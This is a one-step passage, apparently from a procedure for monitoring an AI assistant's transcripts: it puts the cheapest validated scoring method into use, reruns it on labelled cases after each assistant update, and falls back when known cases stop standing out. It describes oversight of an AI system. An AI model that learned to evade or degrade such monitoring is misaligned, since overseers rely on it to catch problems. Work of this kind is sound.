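7. Put the least expensive method that passed these checks into regular use, and rerun it on the labelled transcripts after every update to the assistant. If known cases no longer stand out, stop relying on the scores and return to step 3.
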